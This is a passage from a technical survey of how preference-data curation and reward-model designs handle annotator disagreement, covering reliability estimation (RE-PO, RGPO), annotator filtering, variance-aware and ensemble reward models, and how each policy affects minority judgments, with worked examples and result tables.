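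A clean set can provide the missing information, but as with adjudication, its labels may reflect one expert's taste. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and both are appropriate. They suppose that the true preference favors practical help, so a label from an annotator who values reassurance more counts as noisy. Their method would then correct for a difference in values.

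A better clean set for matters of taste would contain careful judgments from the same population as the original annotators. If 70% of people prefer A when they read attentively and 60% of the original labels favor A, the curator can justify correcting for an error rate of 25% but no higher. The best gap is then 0.85, which still reflects the 30% who prefer B.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

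Another approach attaches the error rate to the person instead of the pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has a correct label and that annotator k gives it with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability. Nobody knows the correct labels or the reliabilities, so RE-PO estimates them in turn with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for such problems:

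1. Start by assuming that every annotator is right 90% of the time.
2. For each label, calculate the probability w that it is correct, using the annotator's current reliability and the model's own prediction.
3. Train the model with w as a soft label.
4. Set each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, then return to step 2.

In practice, the researchers update the reliabilities gradually after each small batch of data. The formula in step 2 is

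w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. If the model has no opinion (p = 0.5), w equals the annotator's reliability. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 picks a response to which the model gives only a 20% chance, w falls to 0.69, so the label still counts in the annotator's favor. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.6, it falls to 0.27, and training moves toward the other response. An annotator's reputation therefore determines how far they can depart from the model before their label is reversed.

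MultiPref's training data came from 227 identified annotators. Llama-3-8B won 44.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons when trained on this data with RE-PO and 39.3% when trained with ordinary DPO. For Mistral-7B, the win rates were 28.8% and 26.4%. The gains were similar after controlling for answer length.

Cao and colleagues ran their main experiments on datasets without annotator identities, so they treated all the labels as the work of one annotator. RE-PO therefore has one reliability value for the whole dataset and discounts labels based only on the model's disagreement with them. It still improved on the standard version of all four training methods with both language models tested. The size of the gain depended on the settings. With DPO on Mistral-7B, the chosen settings raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%, while seven other settings reached 30.1% to 33.4%.

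### When a reliable annotator often dissents

RE-PO measures reliability by agreement with the model, which has learned mostly from the majority. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer long answers and the model has learned to give long answers a 75% chance. One annotator always prefers short answers, would make the same choices again a week later, and judges only pairs of a long and a short answer. For simplicity, keep the model fixed. The annotator's estimated reliability then changes as follows:

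0.90 → 0.75 → 0.50 → 0.25 → 0.10

After two updates, the annotator's choices no longer count, and after that, training treats each vote for a short answer as evidence for the long one. The annotator has made no mistakes, but the model cannot represent someone whose preferences consistently differ.

Agreement on other items offers some protection. Suppose only 40% of this person's pairs are about length, and on the rest they choose responses to which the model gives a 90% chance. Their estimated reliability settles at about 0.85. Each vote for a short answer then gets a w of about 0.65, so it is discounted but still counts in the intended direction. Annotators who mostly judge contested material, such as specialists hired for sensitive topics, are most at risk.

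Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers annotators' true reliabilities if the model already predicts correct preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that starting from a badly misaligned model could cause RE-PO to treat the wrong labels as reliable. In experiments that took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimates tracked the share of errors they had planted at random. On MultiPref, most annotators received high estimates and a smaller group received low ones. Whether the smaller group was careless or had different preferences is unknown.

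### RGPO: votes first, weights later

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use the same procedure but compare annotators with each other instead of with a model. Their method, RGPO, estimates how often each annotator answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible correct answer. This captures habits that a single reliability score misses, such as choosing "tie" to avoid a decision. RGPO combines the votes to find the most probable answer for each pair.

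RGPO then discounts the pairs on which annotators still disagree. It weights each vote for A or B by the annotator's reliability, calculates the entropy H of the result, and multiplies the pair's loss by

½[tanh(1 − H) + 1]

H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and tanh rises smoothly from 0 toward 1. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. The lower weight slows training on the contested pair, but the label is still a plain win for A, so the best gap remains unlimited.

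With Llama-3-8B and MultiPref, Huang and colleagues could separate the effects of the two stages:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Discounting only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Discounting contested pairs alone barely helped. Using reliability estimates helped more, but it also changed which pairs the model was trained on. RGPO drops any pair whose most probable answer is a tie. Under simple voting, 12% of pairs in each dataset were ties, and the reliability estimates raised that share to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping pairs. Deleting the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave part of the gain on Arena-Hard (45.2%)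 but little on the other two measures.

Reliability scores can themselves be unreliable. In MultiPref, the annotators with the lowest scores had mostly labeled very few items, so their scores were very uncertain. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all annotations at the same position in each pair's list as if they came from the same person. If the lists follow the order of collection, the later positions cover mainly the contested responses for which NVIDIA requested extra ratings, and the scores for those positions partly reflect how hard the responses were to judge.

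### Removing inconsistent annotators

A curator can avoid penalizing dissent by checking whether annotators agree with themselves rather than with each other, but an annotator who always prefers short answers would pass this check. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms harm ratings changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

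The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on the 100-point scale than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The inconsistency did not cancel out in the averages, as random inconsistency mostly would. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore makes the dataset stricter, and an assistant trained on the filtered labels would probably refuse more requests.

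Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a reason not to give every annotator equal weight. However, the scale itself could produce some of the pattern. If someone rates nearly every request between 90 and 100, their scores will rarely differ by more than 10 points, while the scores of someone who sees most requests as moderately harmful can vary in both directions. If one annotator rates two similar requests 92 and 100 and another rates them 45 and 62, only the second crosses the researchers' 15-point threshold for inconsistency. Yet the second may have an equally firm view that such requests are moderately harmful. A filter based on score differences could therefore remove annotators for being lenient. Comparing annotators with similar average ratings would help to separate real inconsistency from the effect of the scale.

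A curator could not easily predict who will be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the differences between annotators, so screening people by background would not replace repeated items. For the same reason, the filter is unlikely to remove an entire demographic group, although it clearly removes more of the lenient judgments.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model. As with dropping disputed pairs, a fair comparison would need a test set built without the same filter.

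## Reward models that represent disagreement

A reward model that gives each response a single score can represent a split vote only as a small gap between two scores, which looks the same whether annotators were indifferent or firmly disagreed. Several research teams have built reward models that learn from every vote and output more than one number, such as a range of likely ratings or separate scores from several models. These outputs can show which responses people dispute, but few studies have tested whether such reward models lead to a better assistant.

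### A mean and a variance for each response

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a bell curve for each response. The input is a prompt and a response. The output is a mean μ, which estimates the response's average reward across annotators, and a variance σ², which measures how much annotators differ. When an annotator compares responses A and B, the difference between the two rewards has

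mean: μ_A − μ_B

variance: σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other too, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

The researchers then translated differences into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted probability p of that label, and the loss compares it with v, the share of annotators who chose the label:

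loss = Σ v log(v/p)

This is the KL divergence, summed over all five labels. The table shows the model's predictions for two pairs with equal means and no correlation.

| Standard deviation σ of each response | Tie | Slight preference, each side | Significant preference, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 17% | 24% |

Both pairs would get a soft label of 0.5 and a reward gap of zero. The variance shows that most annotators see little difference in the first pair, while nearly half feel strongly about the second.

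To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and flag the pairs with the lowest values. They chose λ using 500 separate pairs. For HelpSteer2, they also tested the model that they used to find divisive prompts in WildBench, which predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 without assuming a bell curve.

Their measure of success, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the model ranks a pair with significant preferences on both sides as more contested than a pair without them. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

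| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on all five labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

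The best model on each dataset had an AUROC about 0.16 higher than the single-score model. The mean-and-variance model trained on all five labels was as accurate as the single-score model, while the model that predicts each rating was 2.4 points less accurate. The mean-and-variance version trained only on winners, an earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ignores ties and the strength of preferences, was 11 to 13 points less accurate.

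The gain of 0.16 is partly due to a weak baseline, since the single-score models did slightly worse than guessing. Each AUROC could also easily be off by 0.08, because only 11% to 15% of pairs are this strongly contested, or about 55 to 75 of the 500 test pairs.

Even an AUROC of 0.65 produces unreliable flags. Suppose 15% of pairs are contested and a curator flags the 15% that the model ranks highest. If the model's values are normally distributed with equal spread for contested and other pairs, only a little over a quarter of the flagged pairs will be contested. Random selection would give 15%, so the flags help, but not enough to justify dropping or rewriting pairs without checking them.

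A model can also predict the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a label that 20% of annotators choose but a model predicts 80% will choose. The variance, p(1 − p), is 0.16 in both cases. Developers therefore need to check both a model's accuracy and how well it detects disagreement.

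### Anchors for the variance

Many preference datasets record only which response won, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that this isn't enough to determine the variance. If the two rewards are independent, the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If the means are 10 and 0 and both standard deviations are 10, A still wins 76% of the time. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction, so even unlimited votes can't reveal the true scale.

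Zhang and colleagues' model avoids this problem because its labels have fixed boundaries. If every mean and standard deviation were ten times larger, the model would predict far fewer ties. When the data records only which response won, the anchor method gets a scale from labels on individual responses. Each response has two anchor labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Together, the two labels sort responses into poor, average and good.

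Suppose a response exceeds the low threshold with probability q₁ and the high one with probability q₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, probabilities of 84% and 16% give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Probabilities of 60% and 40% give the same mean but a standard deviation of about 4. Training minimizes the soft-label loss on the pairs plus 0.1 times the loss for predicting the three quality levels.

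The researchers tested the method on four datasets with several votes per pair. The datasets had no anchor labels, so the researchers generated them with either a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek judge model, setting the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of that model's scores. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for Llama models of different sizes.

| Dataset | Parameters | Single score, soft labels | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
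|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

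Anchors helped a lot on MultiPref and modestly on HelpSteer3. They made little difference on PersonalLLM or, with the larger model, on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, most gains were about two points or less.

Some of the improvement may come from the anchor labels rather than the variance, because the labels pass on knowledge from strong models. The Skywork model by itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any model in the table. There is no comparison with a single-score model trained on the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from fixing the scale.

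It is also unclear whether the learned variance measures human disagreement. Without anchors, the predicted standard deviations closely followed the predicted means, so they added little information. Anchors weakened this link. The method recovered both the means and the standard deviations in a simulation with known answers, but the simulated anchor labels came from the same distributions as the simulated votes. In the real datasets, each anchor label is one model's assessment of a response.

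The researchers did not test whether high variance predicts a split vote, and they discarded every pair with an even split before training. The PersonalLLM votes come from ten reward models, not from people.

### When ratings form separate clusters

A bell curve poorly describes a response that half of annotators rate 1 and half rate 5, because it peaks at the mean and so implies that 3 is the most common rating. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) found separate clusters in the individual helpfulness ratings for 28% of HelpSteer2 responses, and both low and high ratings for 24%. These shares may overstate the problem because most responses have only three to five ratings, so gaps between them can appear by chance.

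Their reward model, which comes from a different team than the other work by Wang and colleagues, can represent a distribution of any shape. It uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts with a random number and refines it in ten steps into a plausible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which may cluster around several values.

The predicted rewards formed separate clusters for 63% of responses that had both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most 1 point. The model therefore detects some disagreement but often predicts a split where people agree. Its training data had one combined rating per response for each quality, so it contained no examples of two people disagreeing about the same response.

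*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a full distribution, over levels of quality, but it defines valid disagreement more narrowly. Annotators may rate the same two responses differently, such as "good" and "normal" or "good" and "bad", as long as they rank them in the same order. This excludes the diverging preferences that Zhang and colleagues study, where annotators prefer different responses.

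### Several reward models that vote

A third design uses several reward models and counts how many of them prefer each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group pairwise calibrated if its weighted votes match the share of annotators who prefer each response. The method takes pairs of responses with soft labels and doesn't require identifying who cast each vote or sorting annotators into groups.

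Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B. Two reward models can together reproduce this split exactly if one, with a weight of 0.6, scores A well above B and the other, with a weight of 0.4, scores B well above A. A single reward model can represent the same split only by scoring A 0.405 higher than B.

The difference matters when developers train language models on the scores, because reinforcement learning can make a model choose A almost every time, even with that small gap. With two reward models, a developer can train a separate language model on each. If both reward models have large gaps, one language model nearly always gives A and the other B. Using the first for 60% of requests and the second for 40% preserves the original split.

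The weights are the same for every prompt, which limits how well a small group of models can fit the data. With two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the only possible shares for A are 0%, 40%, 60% and 100%, so the estimate for a 75–25 split would be off by at least 15 points. More models allow finer distinctions. If k randomly chosen annotators each had an equally weighted reward model that captured their preferences perfectly, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the true share.

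Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect match is computationally intractable, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. They therefore build the group one model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the soft labels, using the squared difference between its predicted probability and the vote share as the loss.
2. Subtract the group's current vote from each soft label. If the first model votes for A on a 60–40 pair, the remainder is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.
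3. Train the next model on the remainders. A negative one pushes it toward B.
4. Adjust all the weights to fit the vote shares as closely as possible, then return to step 2.

The experiments used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries, and each reward model started from Llama-3-8B. On new prompts, two to four models together matched the vote shares better than any single model that always votes for one side. Improvement tapered off at around six models.

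That comparison uses a weak baseline. On a 60–40 pair, a single model that can predict only 0% or 100% has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16, but a Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 0.405 predicts 60% and has no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several models predict vote shares better than one model trained on soft labels. The advantage of several models is that each has a definite ranking, which a developer can use to train a distinct assistant.

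These rankings may not correspond to any real group of people. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether they prefer long or short answers, and also on whether they like headings. Those who prefer long answers could be the ones who like headings or the ones who dislike them. Two equally weighted reward models can match both splits with either combination. When there are three or more responses, pairwise votes also don't determine how many people would rank each one first.

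Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with annotators unusually often, but they guarantee only a loose limit on the added error. Removing models whose disagreement rate is roughly five times the lowest achievable rate could raise the typical error by as much as 25 percentage points.

### What the language model does with the information

The simplest choice is to average the predicted rewards and train as usual. This brings back a single score, which depends on how far apart each reward model scores the two responses. In the 60–40 example, if the first model scores A higher by 1 and the second scores B higher by 1, A wins by 0.2 on average. If the second model instead scores B higher by 3, B wins by 0.6. Pairwise calibration determines only which response each model ranks higher, so the votes don't show which of these averages is right.

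Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with rewards from their diffusion model. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for language models trained with two single-score reward models. On Arena-Hard, all three scored 2.0 or less. The researchers normally average the sampled rewards, so the small gain on MT-Bench is not evidence that information about disagreement helped.

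A developer can also steer the language model away from contested answers by subtracting a penalty for variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives this score for a bell curve:

μ − σ²/(2β)

If the standard deviation is 1, the deduction is 0.5 points when β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 1 and 5 points when β is 0.1. The formula assumes that the true reward is uncertain and that the developer wants to be cautious. These assumptions make sense if the reward model was trained on few similar answers. They are harder to justify if people simply disagree, because a joke that most users love and some hate would lose points relative to a bland reply that nobody minds.

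Several experiments support some caution in scoring answers. In the anchor study, picking the best of several answers worked better when the score gave more weight to the lower end of each answer's predicted range. During reinforcement learning, the 1-billion-parameter language models trained with anchored rewards improved or held steady, while the one trained with a mean and variance but no anchors soon got worse. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations when choosing among answers and gained only 0.06 to 0.38 points.

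None of these experiments tested whether the penalty makes answers blander. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces rewards where annotations vary, but relies on hand-crafted annotations. It notes that most methods ignore uncertainty about preferences once the reward model is finished.

Reward models can also leave close decisions to a person. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of their diffusion model's decisions that were least certain, accuracy on the remaining helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. On problems with checkable answers, the average gain was 2.8 points. They did not compare this method with setting aside the pairs whose average scores were closest, which any reward model allows.

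Asking for clarification would suit underspecified prompts, which Zhang and colleagues found in about a fifth of diverging pairs. *CLAIM* (2026) trains language models to ask such questions, but the trigger is the model's own uncertainty, detected when its sampled answers differ in meaning. None of the teams behind the three main designs tested whether predicted annotator disagreement could serve as the trigger. Such a trigger would also need to distinguish ambiguous requests from clear ones that people want answered differently, since a question helps only if the user's reply would change the answer.

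A group of reward models can adapt to a user by giving more weight to the models that match the user's choices. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this with one to five labeled examples and reports a 20% improvement in reward model accuracy across 32 personalization tasks. The models must differ enough for this to work. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), an ordinary group built on a shared base did no better than a single reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) fits separate parameters to each user.

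Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use language models trained on different rewards. A developer could show users several answers or combine them into one, choose the language model that best fits each user, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. They add that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly sensitive topics.

Instead of training these language models, they had each reward model choose the best of 100 answers to the same prompt. The reward models ranked the answers differently, but in the published examples their top choices varied more in style than in substance. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, all five chosen answers were cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. Zhang and colleagues also left training language models to future work, so neither study shows how these designs affect a finished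 assistant.

### Keeping the votes

These methods need datasets in which several annotators judged the same pair, and few projects release them. Halpern and colleagues could not use many public collections because each person had rated different responses. In the Reddit data, most comparisons had one label, which left only 3,217 usable pairs. As a result, much of the evidence from human annotators for all three designs comes from the same two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have about four votes per pair.

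Even a soft label doesn't distinguish ties from strong opposing preferences, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues' loss requires. To support all three designs, a dataset needs every annotator's judgment of each item, including ties and the strength of each preference. Annotator identities are optional for these designs but would let researchers check whether the same people consistently disagree.

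Filtering a dataset before release can hide disagreement. In the original version of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA allowed a response's ratings to differ by at most 2 points. No response could therefore have ratings of both 1 and 5, the combination that Zhang and colleagues' best detector is designed to find. Zhang's team could train this detector only because NVIDIA had kept the excluded ratings.

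## What each policy does to minority judgments

A curator can keep every vote and still produce an assistant that ignores the judgments of outvoted annotators. Whether this happens depends on how the votes become labels, how the assistant uses the resulting scores, and who was in the annotator pool.

### A 20% minority under each policy

Suppose 20% of annotators consistently prefer short answers and 80% prefer long ones. Five annotators, drawn at random from a large pool, judge each pair of a long and a short answer. The probability that exactly k of the five belong to the minority is

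P(k) = [5! / (k!(5 − k)!)] × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5−k)

| Votes for the short answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 32.77% | 40.96% | 20.48% | 5.12% | 0.64% | 0.03% |

The short answer wins the majority label only with three or more votes, which happens in 5.8% of pairs. If the curator keeps only pairs with at least four matching votes, 74.4% of pairs remain, and the short answer wins 0.9% of those.

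The table below compares several policies. The last column gives the best reward gap in favor of the long answer, assuming the reward model treats all these pairs alike.

| Policy | Pairs kept | Labels favoring the short answer | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 100% | 20% on average | 1.39 |
| Majority label | 100% | 5.8% | 2.79 |
| Keep if at least four agree | 74.4% | 0.9% | 4.70 |
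| Keep if all five agree | 32.8% | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| One adjudicator who prefers long answers settles every split vote | 100% | 0.03% | 8.05 |
| Majority label, then flip whatever a model trained on these labels rejects | 100% | 0% | unlimited |

The adjudicator has so much influence because 67% of the pairs have a split vote. If the adjudicator preferred short answers instead, the labels would favor short answers in 67% of the pairs.

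With majority voting, adding annotators reduces the share of labels that reflect the minority view. If 20% of annotators hold that view, it becomes the label 20% of the time with one annotator per pair, 10.4% with three, 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine. A filter that removes inconsistent annotators would keep these dissenters, but the HelpSteer3 filter could still discard their votes.

### Why an assistant can still ignore the 20%

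Soft labels preserve the minority's share in the data, but the long answer still scores 1.39 points higher. An assistant that always gives the highest-scoring answer will therefore always give the long one, just as it would with majority labels. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty β of 0.1 has nearly the same effect, as it did with the 60–40 split, turning odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to one.

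The 20% figure also doesn't show which users lose out. If every user preferred short answers a random fifth of the time, each would get their preferred length 80% of the time. If the same fifth of users always preferred short answers, those users would never get the length they prefer. Average satisfaction would be 80% in both cases.

Being in the minority is also more common than any single split suggests. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user can be outvoted on formality, detail and communication style at once. If each of these preferences splits users 80–20 and the three are independent, 49% of users are in the minority on at least one.

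A compromise answer could sometimes satisfy both groups, but pairwise votes may not reveal it. Suppose an 80% majority would rate a long answer 9 out of 10 and a medium one 8, while the minority would rate them 1 and 8. The long answer wins 80% of the votes, but the medium one has a higher average rating, 8 compared with 7.4. A curator who collects ratings can see this difference.

### Policies compared on trained language models

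In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how several policies affect trained language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. The team then trained seven language models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers.

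| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement may have done poorly because it left too little data, only about 260 responses. Averaging and using one rater's score both give one label per response, so the amount of data can't explain why averaging did better. But averaging also cancels random errors, so it could help even if no rater held a legitimate minority view.

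Lower toxicity does not necessarily mean better treatment of raters in the minority, since those who found the original responses acceptable may have wanted less change. Ali and colleagues did not test how well each model suited the outvoted raters.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping all ratings and taking the majority vote. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 to 0.44), so a single label for "women" or "conservatives" would also hide many dissenters.

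*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with a method that learns different preference patterns separately. In a controlled setting without label noise, learning the patterns separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

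Another approach trains a reward model for each group and then improves the assistant for whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this performs poorly when that group is a minority. A small group supplies few labels, which probably makes its reward model unreliable. Their alternative, which learns traits that the groups share, improved win rates by up to 20%.

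### What majority labels miss in safety ratings

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues looked for safety concerns that majority labels hide. They used 350 conversations from the DICES dataset, all rated by the same 123 people. A language model first marked which concepts, such as false claims or a change of subject, appeared in each conversation. A simple classifier then learned which combinations of concepts led an annotator or a group to call a conversation unsafe.

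The team fitted one classifier to the overall majority labels and others to the majority labels within each group, defined by gender, age, education or ethnicity. Most groups had their own rules for identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority called safe. The rules explained less of the dissent among annotators who were Gen Z, female, white or college-educated. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority already reflected many of their views.

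In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot made a comment about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice. College-educated annotators called it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe.

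The same data contained plain mistakes. Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Recording those votes as a minority's values would be wrong.

These are classifiers, not reward models, and their rules can only count toward an "unsafe" label, so they can't show that a group finds the majority too strict. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's classifier. That would let cautious groups add "unsafe" labels but give permissive groups no way to remove them. An assistant trained to follow the combined classifier would probably refuse more often.

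### Confident errors on hate speech

HateXplain contains 20,148 social media posts, and three crowd workers labeled each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, to classify the posts. These are again classifiers, not reward models. The workers disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The last column shows how confident each classifier was, on average, when it misclassified one of these 405 posts.

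| Trained on | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each annotator separately, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the methods solves the problem, because accuracy on disputed posts stays low. But they measure accuracy against the majority label, which is nearly random on these posts. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful and 40% offensive. If three of them split two to one, the probability that the majority chose "hateful" is

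3(0.6² × 0.4) / [3(0.6² × 0.4) + 3(0.6 × 0.4²)] = 0.6

Even a classifier given the exact split in labels would be right only 60% of the time on these contested posts, so the trained classifier's 58% accuracy doesn't show that it failed to learn. Its overconfidence is more worrying. The majority labels it was trained on didn't show that these posts were contested, and its confidence averaged 71% even when it was wrong.

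The third method learned from each annotator separately but averaged the predictions at the end, so the majority again determined the result. On disputed posts, only about 31% of its predictions matched a minority annotator, compared with 29% for the classifier trained on majority labels.

The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. On the hateful-or-offensive posts, annotators who chose different labels shared more than half of their highlighted words on average, about the same as those who agreed. This suggests that they noticed the same content but applied different standards to it. Carelessness is also possible, since someone can highlight an obvious slur and then click the wrong category. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate different standards from noise.

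### Predicting each person's judgment

If an assistant could predict what each user considers acceptable, it would not need to choose between the majority and the minority. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *PLURIHARMS*, using a dataset of the same name in which 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. They gave language models 100 of the prompts with either one person's ratings or the average ratings, then had the models predict each person's ratings of the other 50.

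GPT-5 was off by 25.6 points on a 100-point scale with the average ratings and by 19.5 points, or 24% less, with the person's own ratings. GPT-4.1 did about as well, with errors of 25.4 and 19.6 points. Without any examples, its error was 26.3 points, so the average ratings barely helped. Random guessing gave an error of 38.6 points.

Some of this gain may come from learning how people use the scale. If one person rarely goes above 60 and another often chooses 95, a model can improve its predictions by learning these habits, without learning anything about their values. The remaining error partly reflects the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in the same annotators' ratings. The experiment also involved only predicting ratings of prompts, not training a reward model.

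Li and colleagues found that group membership was a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included.

Models that predict individual annotators' judgments are also less accurate for people who disagree with others more often. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets of ratings and labels. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people gave the same text a different rating. Squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range for each one-standard-deviation increase in this disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). Leaving out any one family of methods did not change the conclusion.

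In the example of long and short answers, a dissenter disagrees with 80% of other annotators and a member of the majority with 20%. That difference is 2.5 standard deviations, so if the average relationship held there, the dissenters' error would be about 0.06 higher than the majority's.

More data from dissenters might not make their ratings easier to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many texts an annotator had rated and how well the methods they studied predicted that person's ratings. But they did not test the effect of collecting more ratings from the same person, and none of the methods was a reward model.

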